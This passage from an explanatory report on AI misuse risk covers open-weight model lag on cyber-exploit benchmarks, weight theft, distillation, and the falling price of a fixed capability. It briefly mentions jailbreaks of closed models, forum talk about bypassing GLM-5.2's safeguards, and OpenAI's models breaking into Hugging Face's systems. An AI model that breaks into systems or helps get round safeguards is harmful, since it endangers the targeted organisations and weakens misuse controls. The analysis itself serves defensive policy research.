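AISI and CAISI did not give a lag in months for Kimi K3. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. They also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working exploits, using a benchmark called ExploitBench. The Decoder gives the scores as 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The American models gained the most serious kind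 of control, the ability to run arbitrary code, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not gain it for any.

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview had shown in April that a model could do this, so occasional success became possible with open weights about four months later. The best closed models, however, succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting limited which tests they could run, and their overall cyber score for it comes from ExploitBench alone.

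Other estimates fall in a similar range. 4o4-ai, quoting Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a study that rated security tasks by how long they take human professionals and put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the best closed models. On an Epoch test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) cites a common rule of thumb that open models lag by six months to a year, and its physicists find open models less useful for their own work.

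The newest estimate, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

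| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, at release | 2 months |
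| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general index, at release | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Models for a consumer graphics card, general performance | up to 12 months |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from when researchers measure the lag, which grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. If a new leading open-weight model arrived every 60 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would average 64 + 30 = 94 days. Raschka's figures, which are measured at release, are therefore lower than a daily average of the same data.

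The estimated lag also depends on what counts as a match. Edwards and Emberson re-estimated their index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This is a generous test, and requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher would have raised the average lag from four months to six. This choice may explain much of the apparent disagreement with CAISI's overall figure.

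Models get similar scores on easy or familiar tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's own tests.

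Trends in the lag are equally sensitive to the choice of benchmark. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) plotted the lag on a popular Artificial Analysis index and found it shrinking steadily, with a straight-line fit reaching zero on 3 December 2026. But the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout, and much of the improvement was in coding. On 3 December, Raschka's chart, which uses a different index from the same firm, still showed a lag of three months.

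*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using any single set of benchmarks to compare models over a long period, because old tests may be too easy to separate new models and new tests may be too hard for old models to score on at all.

The scoring method can change whether open-weight or closed models score higher. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a cyber defence benchmark. At one stage, the median open-weight model scored 0.63 against the median closed model's 0.43 under the original scoring, but 0.63 against 0.70 under the new scoring. The best open-weight and best closed models were within 0.04 of each other at every stage. A defensive task like this would suggest that open-weight models barely lag closed ones, while ExploitBench suggests a large lag.

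A small difference in reliability matters more over a long task. Suppose one model completes each step of an attack 99 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent. Over 32 independent steps, the first has a 72 per cent chance of finishing (0.99³²) and the second has a 19 per cent chance (0.95³²). Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry them, but the example helps to explain why GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on AISI's simulated network than on its narrow tasks.

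Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the testing organisation METR to estimate that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Because the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, Mozilla calculates that they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla found that either kind of model would do for tasks that take a person under eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

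**Models held back from release.** Raschka counted only publicly available closed models, and the Epoch index covers only models with enough public test results. If a company keeps a stronger model to itself, both methods understate how far behind open-weight models are. AISI and CAISI can sometimes test models that the public can't use, and they switch off many safeguards on closed models to measure their full ability.

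If the public version of a closed model refuses a dangerous task, the model's score with safeguards off doesn't help an attacker. An open-weight model six months behind could then be the best one available for that task, and a short lag on a general index may matter little.

### Preparation time

The lag gives defenders time to prepare by using a capability before it is available without safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders for this reason. Fasano and colleagues report that it was used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September 2026, five months after the announcement, they had concluded that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building exploits from start to finish.

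Barry's estimate seems to conflict with this, because six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August launch was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. But an index measures performance across many tests, and a model can gain one important ability while remaining weaker overall. The time to prepare for that ability may run out before the index shows that the open-weight model has caught up.

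The period also helps only defenders who have access. Saxe complains that restrictions on Mythos kept it from many defenders just as attackers gained a strong open-weight model. Some defenders have used open weights too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

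## Leaks, theft, distillation and rival developers

A capability can also spread even if its developer never publishes the weights. Someone may leak or steal them, a competitor may train a model on the original model's answers, or another company may develop the same capability independently.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anybody could download them. RAND counts at least one known irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

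A public leak gives attackers much the same access as deliberate publication, but it can come much sooner after a model's announcement. LLaMA's weights leaked within days, while a rival open-weight model usually takes months to catch up.

Honest users gain less from a leak than from a release because they face two limits that criminals don't. A business that respects the licence won't build a product on leaked weights, and a reputable hosting company would probably refuse to offer them.

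### Who could steal a model's weights

RAND's study of weight theft matches its five categories of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers in the third category and below.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
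| Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

An insider usually has much less money than a crime syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a similar investment.

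In 2024 RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach SL5. Some of the experts it interviewed thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres.

The budgets in the table can make theft look more expensive than it is for a state. RAND gives the example of a $500,000 method for breaking into the Chrome browser. An agency that has already paid for such a method can use it against many targets, so the access barrier for one more theft may be low. RAND also notes that most state-backed groups stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. A developer could therefore believe defenders still have time to prepare when a hostile state already has the model.

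A thief may also take a model that the developer never meant to release, without the public version's filters. The lag could then be zero, or the thief could have the capability before any customer does.

Theft does not necessarily spread the capability widely. A state that steals weights to get ahead of its rivals would lose that advantage by publishing them, and would also alert the victim. A criminal group might prefer to sell access. In either case, only one organisation and perhaps its customers would gain access. This could still be very dangerous, because an organisation that can steal a well-guarded model probably has the skill and money to use it.

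Thieves can also steal training methods and other design know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to cover these. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. But the method can improve every model they train afterwards.

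Ideas are harder to guard than weights because some can be explained in a short conversation. The experts that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much at conferences or social events. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

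### How distillation works

Distillation copies some of a model's behaviour without copying its weights. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when a company distils a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service.

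Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

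Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade work against a marking scheme, which supplies scores for reinforcement learning, where a model is trained by rewarding good results. Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, so that DeepSeek's own model could learn the intermediate steps.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used resellers with large networks of fraudulent accounts, about 24,000 in total. Each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges, so one account's traffic might not look unusual. Anthropic noticed the pattern when it compared hundreds of accounts and found similar prompts arriving tens of thousands of times.

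Distillation can be cheap compared with training a leading model from scratch. If each exchange used 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, it would cost 5.5 cents at the price of Claude Opus 4.6, and 16 million exchanges would cost $880,000. The real exchanges may have been much longer, but even ten times that amount is about a ninth of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. The copying company must still pay to train its own model. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of collecting the answers, so a price fall can help open a new access path.

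Copying can also start quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The delay before a rival has a similar model then depends mostly on how long training takes. If a developer gives a model only to trusted partners, a rival has to get past that restriction before it can start copying.

The copying company gains the capability first. Its customers follow, and if it publishes the weights, everyone else does too.

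### Evidence and allegation

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies with "high confidence". Its evidence includes internet addresses, details of the requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies that saw the same behaviour. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also competes with the three companies, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for American restrictions on chip exports, which it supports.

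Axios reported that OpenAI also accused Chinese companies, including the three Anthropic named, of large-scale distillation. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation that named the same three companies, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

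China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander" in April, PC Gamer reported, and China also dismissed the September claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered Anthropic's allegations in February.

The accounts agree that large-scale querying took place, although the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' records. The evidence is weaker on how much any particular model gained from it. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment for its article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US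 government, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had less than seven weeks to do the copying.

Anthropic says the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gives no measurement. DeepSeek's exchanges make up less than 1 per cent of the reported total, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how useful they were. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results.

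### What distillation may fail to copy

Through distillation, a model can learn only from the answers its developer collects. The Decoder attributes Kimi K3's weak exploit scores to this limit, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that work. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with those safeguards switched off, and therefore measured abilities that a distiller could hardly copy.

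If this is right, a classifier protects against misuse of the original model and also keeps some dangerous abilities out of the copies. But this explanation is The Decoder's inference, not a finding of the two institutes. Building exploits may simply be difficult for any developer some months behind. GLM-5.2's stronger cyber results also fit the explanation poorly. If Z.ai did use distillation to build GLM-5.2, either much of the cyber ability transferred or Z.ai developed it separately.

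Safeguards probably don't transfer well through distillation. Anthropic considers distilled models "unlikely to retain" them. It offers no test results, but the claim is plausible. A classifier is a separate program, so training on a model's answers doesn't copy it, and a company that wants good code has no reason to collect refusals. The copying company must add its own safeguards, and whether it does depends more on its policies than on the training method.

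Kratsios argues that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as methods of detecting distillation improve. Better detection could slow later copies, but it would not remove an ability from weights people have already downloaded.

### Rival developers and falling training costs

A company can also reach a capability without copying anyone. It needs computing power, data and good algorithms, and developers publish many of their methods. A competitor's success shows that the goal is achievable. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Chinese company 360 Technology said it had developed its own version, according to Axios.

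Falling training costs let more companies try to match existing capabilities. The usual measure of this decline is catch-up progress, the rate at which the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023, or a nearly threefold reduction each year.

The rate appears to be faster for more recent models. One way to estimate it is to choose a score on a general index, find the models that reached it with successively less training compute, and fit a line to the decline. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given score fell about 16-fold a year at the median across scores, and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average. If the computing power for the first model at some level cost $100 million, the computing power to match it a year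 later would cost about $35 million at the older rate, $6 million at the median rate and under $2 million at the average rate.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. It still cost more to run, because it used many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token. Lower training costs therefore don't guarantee lower running costs.

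The faster estimates are fragile because the same data give anything from a twofold to a 30,000-fold yearly fall, depending on the score chosen, and one unusual model can change the result. Newer developers may also have tuned their models to the tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can score higher with more computation at inference, so some of the apparent saving is a cost moved from training to use.

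Some small models are also distilled from larger ones, and the estimates leave out what the larger models cost to train. This omission hardly matters for counting the companies that can catch up, because the larger models already exist. But part of the measured progress therefore comes from distillation, and that part would slow down if developers could prevent copying.

Computing power for the final training run is only part of a company's costs. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing power for V3's final run, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A newcomer that saw only the $5.6 million figure would badly underestimate the cost of entering the market.

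### The "meek models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argues that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders, even if the leaders keep spending more (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI*, 2026). It compares a "meek" model, with a constant training budget of $1,000, with a leading model whose budget starts at the same level and grows 3.6-fold a year. The leading model pulls ahead at first, but the gap later narrows because each further increase in computing power improves the model less.

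A simplified calculation with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's prediction error is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is the effective computing power used in training. Suppose also that better chips and algorithms quadruple what a dollar buys each year. The meek developer's C then grows 4-fold a year, and the leader's grows 4 × 3.6 = 14.4-fold. After t years, the gap between their errors, as a fraction of the avoidable error at the start, is

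gap = 4^(−0.15t) − 14.4^(−0.15t)

The gap peaks at about 24 per cent after three and a half years. It falls to 11 per cent after ten years, when the leader is spending $366 million, and to under 2 per cent after twenty.

A small gap in prediction error may still matter a great deal. The error is averaged over ordinary text, so a slightly better model could be much more reliable at a long cyberattack. Scores on a test with a maximum also converge as models near it, even if the models still differ on harder tasks. The researchers accept that the pattern could break with new training methods, or with models that learn from synthetic data instead of imitating people. They also note that small differences can have large effects in contests between adversaries, which include attacks on defended networks.

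Misuse can spread even if rival developers never catch up with the leaders. An attacker needs a model good enough for a particular harm, and it may not matter that somebody else has a better one. If the task's difficulty is fixed, cheaper training will eventually bring the capability within reach of more developers. Against an active defender, however, the attacker may need to keep up with the best models.

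### Closed rivals with weaker safeguards

A rival can open an access path without publishing anything. In the earlier example of a guarded capability, an attacker paid $50,000 to get past the safeguards and $1,000 to run the model. If a second company sells an equally good closed model that also costs $1,000 to run, but its safeguards cost only $2,000 to get past, the attacker's total falls from $51,000 to $3,000, the same as when someone published the weights. The first company's safeguards no longer determine what the attack costs, even though they are as strong as before.

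Attackers need only one poorly protected model, and each new developer increases the chance that one exists. If every company independently had a 10 per cent chance of offering such a model, the chance of at least one would be 41 per cent with five companies and 88 per cent with twenty. Real companies' chances aren't independent, because they copy each other's practices and face the same laws.

Attackers also tell each other which models have weak safeguards. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. GLM-5.2 has open weights, but similar advice could send users to a closed service. FAR.AI's jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed that some closed models also have serious weaknesses.

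The lag between rival developers of closed models can be very short. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month. GPT-5.5 took over a simulated company network less reliably than Mythos Preview, but it sometimes succeeded. How long defenders had to prepare therefore depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's restrictions.

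Unlike a developer that has published its weights, a rival that keeps its model closed can still repair its safeguards, ban customers or withdraw the model. But it has to notice the misuse and be willing to act, and an attacker who loses one account may already have another elsewhere.

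## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

The fixed-capability price is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a stated level of performance. It determines when someone who already has an access path can afford to use that capability. Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because the studies measure different things.

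### Why the best model can cost more each year

The price of the best available performance can rise while the price of any fixed level of performance falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the best-scoring model of the day rose three- to eighteenfold a year.

They illustrate this with invented figures. Suppose inference becomes ten times cheaper, but improving the best score by 1 per cent takes 100 times as much inference. The old best score then costs a tenth of its earlier price, while the new one costs ten times that earlier price. In practice, the best scores can be very expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

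Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar split in token prices. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, with no clear trend among models that cost over $5 per million input tokens. The evidence is weak, because the fitted curves explain only 19, 31 and 3 per cent of the variation in the three groups. The top group could also hardly show a large fall, because Du sorted the models by price and any that fell below $5 left the group.

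### Price per token and price per job

Token prices can be a poor guide to what a job costs. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on twelve kinds of task. In 32 per cent of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was listed at 80 per cent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38 per cent more across all the tasks.

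The main reason is that some models use far more tokens than others: one could use ten times as many thinking tokens as another on the same question. Token use also varied by up to 9.7-fold between repeated runs of one model on one question, so an attacker could not reliably predict the cost of a single attempt.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

Threshold studies choose a score on a test, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a trend to the prices. In 2025 Epoch AI did this for six tests, including GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on that exam in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 per cent at $0.12 per million tokens. On the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year.

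Epoch AI's rates for other scores and tests ranged from 9- to 900-fold a year. The top figure appears to come from four models over seven months, during which the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The 900-fold rate assumes that the fitted trend continues for a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. It also used prices per token, which don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

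Gundlach and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the tokens that each model used on a whole test by the token prices at the time. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted the equation

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

Here t is time in years, and the logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where scores have little room to move. The number of interest is β₂, the yearly change in the log price at a constant score. The analysis concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

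| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

A value below 1 means the price rose, so the programming data are compatible with no fall in price. This uncertainty matters for research on misuse because fixing software is closer to hacking than taking a science exam is.

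Among recent large studies, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) estimates the fastest fall in price. It uses the cheapest way to reach each score across different models, reasoning settings and token limits. On five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the price of reaching a given score has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that in January 2025 one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a fall of more than 700-fold. The average fall in the study was much slower, at 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics.

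The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest when models have only just reached it. Roodman and Bye report that the price falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A dangerous capability that has only just appeared may therefore get cheaper much faster than one that models have had for years.

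The price doesn't always fall smoothly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's costs on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related measure that also counts failed attempts. It divides the cost of an attempt by the chance of success, so a $2 attempt that works one time in ten costs $20 per correct answer. This suits an attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the measure fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold a year on another.

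### What makes the price fall

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in price into the effects of competition, hardware and algorithms. Any company can host an open-weight model, so hosts can't charge much more than the cost of computing. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models and 5.3-fold a year for all models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference between open and closed models mainly to competition, which forces developers of closed models to accept lower profit margins.

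The cost of hardware for a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year, or 1.43-fold. Dividing the science test's 4.6-fold annual price fall by 1.43 leaves 3.2-fold, which the paper attributes to algorithms. The same calculation for the mathematics test gives 3.3-fold. Both figures are uncertain, and the 90 per cent interval for the science test runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

"Algorithms" here includes better training data, distillation, and designs that use only part of a model for each token. Most of these gains arrive in new models. An attacker who keeps using the same downloaded copy benefits from cheaper hardware and better software for running it, but has to switch models to get the other gains.

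### Price changes across the whole market

Economists have long had to measure the price of goods whose quality keeps changing, such as computers. One method is a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for quality and then tracks the price at constant quality. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied it to AI models with a dataset of 21,024 posted prices. Within each period the equation is

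log p = α + β·θ + δₜ

where p is the price per token, θ is the model's capability, estimated from its benchmark scores, and β is the extra price that goes with extra capability. The term δₜ is different for each month, and its changes show how the price moves when capability stays the same.

From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's index fell by about 40 per cent a year (0.51 in natural logs), with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. Following only the price of each existing model gives a fall of 7 per cent a year, because developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale and instead sell a better one at a similar price.

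The decline was uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05 in logs, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28, so it may have changed modestly in either direction.

Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task but could not establish that it fell, because Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model uses per task, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. The estimates also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level of performance, so Zhu can't use them to test the 13-fold figure. An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported that the price per task fell, but Zhu has withdrawn that claim.

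A threshold calculation for roughly the same months gives a very different result. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post, uses measured costs per task from Artificial Analysis. Reaching a given score on that firm's general index cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 and $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall. OpenAI's price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna at the end of July may explain part of the difference, since it came too late to affect Zhu's index much, which ends that month.

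### Why the methods disagree

A small example shows how a threshold price and a hedonic index can differ so much. Suppose a market has three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, priced at $1, $4 and $16 per job. A fourth model then arrives with a capability of 3 at $2 per job, and the other prices stay the same.

The threshold price of capability 3 falls from $16 to $2, while the price of capability 1 doesn't change. An index that follows existing models doesn't move either, because none of their prices changed. A hedonic regression on these figures gives a 35 per cent fall, because the $16 model is still on sale and has the same weight as the new one.

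An attacker who needs capability 3 will pay $2, whatever other sellers charge. A threshold measure is therefore the better guide to what attackers can afford. A hedonic index would suit a statistical agency that wants to know how AI prices have changed for buyers in general.

Zhu's index also gives every listing the same weight, even if hardly anyone uses the model. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, a simpler version of the index fell about sevenfold a year. When Zhu weighted those models by the tokens customers used, it fell about 21-fold. The models all come from one marketplace, so the result may not hold more widely, but it suggests that prices fell much faster for active buyers than the main index shows.

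| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Cheapest price per token for a set score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole test at a set score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest cost per question for a set score | 13-fold |
| Zhu, cheapest models | Lowest price per token above a set capability | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Price per token at constant capability, whole market | 1.7-fold |
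| Zhu, existing models | Price per token of the same models over time | 1.07-fold |

Zhu's figures for the cheapest models are low for a threshold measure. They use prices per token, so they miss any saving from models that need fewer tokens. They also track capability levels that a quarter to a half of the models on sale in January 2025 had already reached, and the price of an older capability tends to fall more slowly.

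None of these studies accounts for access barriers or sets its capability threshold at a dangerous level. AISI's cost figures for simulated cyberattacks are closer to what an attacker would pay, but they cover too short a period to show a trend.

### When models have seen the test

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model then scores higher than its real ability would justify.

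In a threshold study, the cheapest model that passes the test sets the price. If just one small, cheap model passes because it was trained on the answers, the measured price drops at once, even though the real price of the ability hasn't changed. Tuning small models to the test causes a milder version of the same error.

One contaminated model has little effect on a hedonic index, which uses the whole market. But if newer models were generally trained on more of the tests, the index overstates how much quality has improved, and so how far the price has fallen. Zhu checked nine of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Six behaved differently for models released in different years, which contamination would produce, though there could be other causes.

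Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated price decline fell from 0.51 to 0.34 a year in logs, and the new interval included zero. In a version that treats each capability score as exact, the estimate fell from 0.89 to 0.38. The index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, and removing the six changed those distances.

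Both methods probably overstate how quickly useful skills get cheaper. Memorising a test can raise a model's score, but it doesn't help in a real attack, where the target is usually unfamiliar.

### Is inference cost a lasting burden?

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that cheaper inference will keep up with the growing need for it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) restates his argument and answers it. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for more tokens to get the benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but every use of the model adds a new inference cost.

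Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, a 100-fold increase in inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, the computing power used for training would have to increase 100-fold twice, or 10,000-fold in total, to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference. If developers have to rely on inference for further progress, new abilities will continue to be expensive to use when they first appear.

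The evidence on AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, has a related gap. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that METR's graphs show models handling ever longer tasks, from a few seconds of human work to a few hours, but leave out what the work costs. Costs could rise because models are doing larger jobs, or because models cost more for each hour of human work they do. Only the second makes AI more expensive compared with a person.

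Epoch AI accepts in its reply that costs per use can be high at first but disputes that they stay high. Smaller models learn to match larger ones, often through distillation. Models also learn to reason in fewer words, and both hardware and the software that runs models improve. Reaching about 27 per cent on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months.

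If the price falls tenfold each year, a job that costs $50,000 when it first becomes possible would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its horizontal axis, and better training methods could have improved the returns since then.

The reply has weak points, some of which Epoch AI concedes. A model may need a minimum size to work well as an agent, no matter how much its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may be overstated.

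Later evidence mostly favours Epoch AI on the price of a fixed capability. Seven months after the reply, Emberson and Roodman found that this price was falling faster than the five- to tenfold rate assumed in the reply. But Ord is partly right about progress at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant, though higher spending had a much smaller effect in mathematics and programming.

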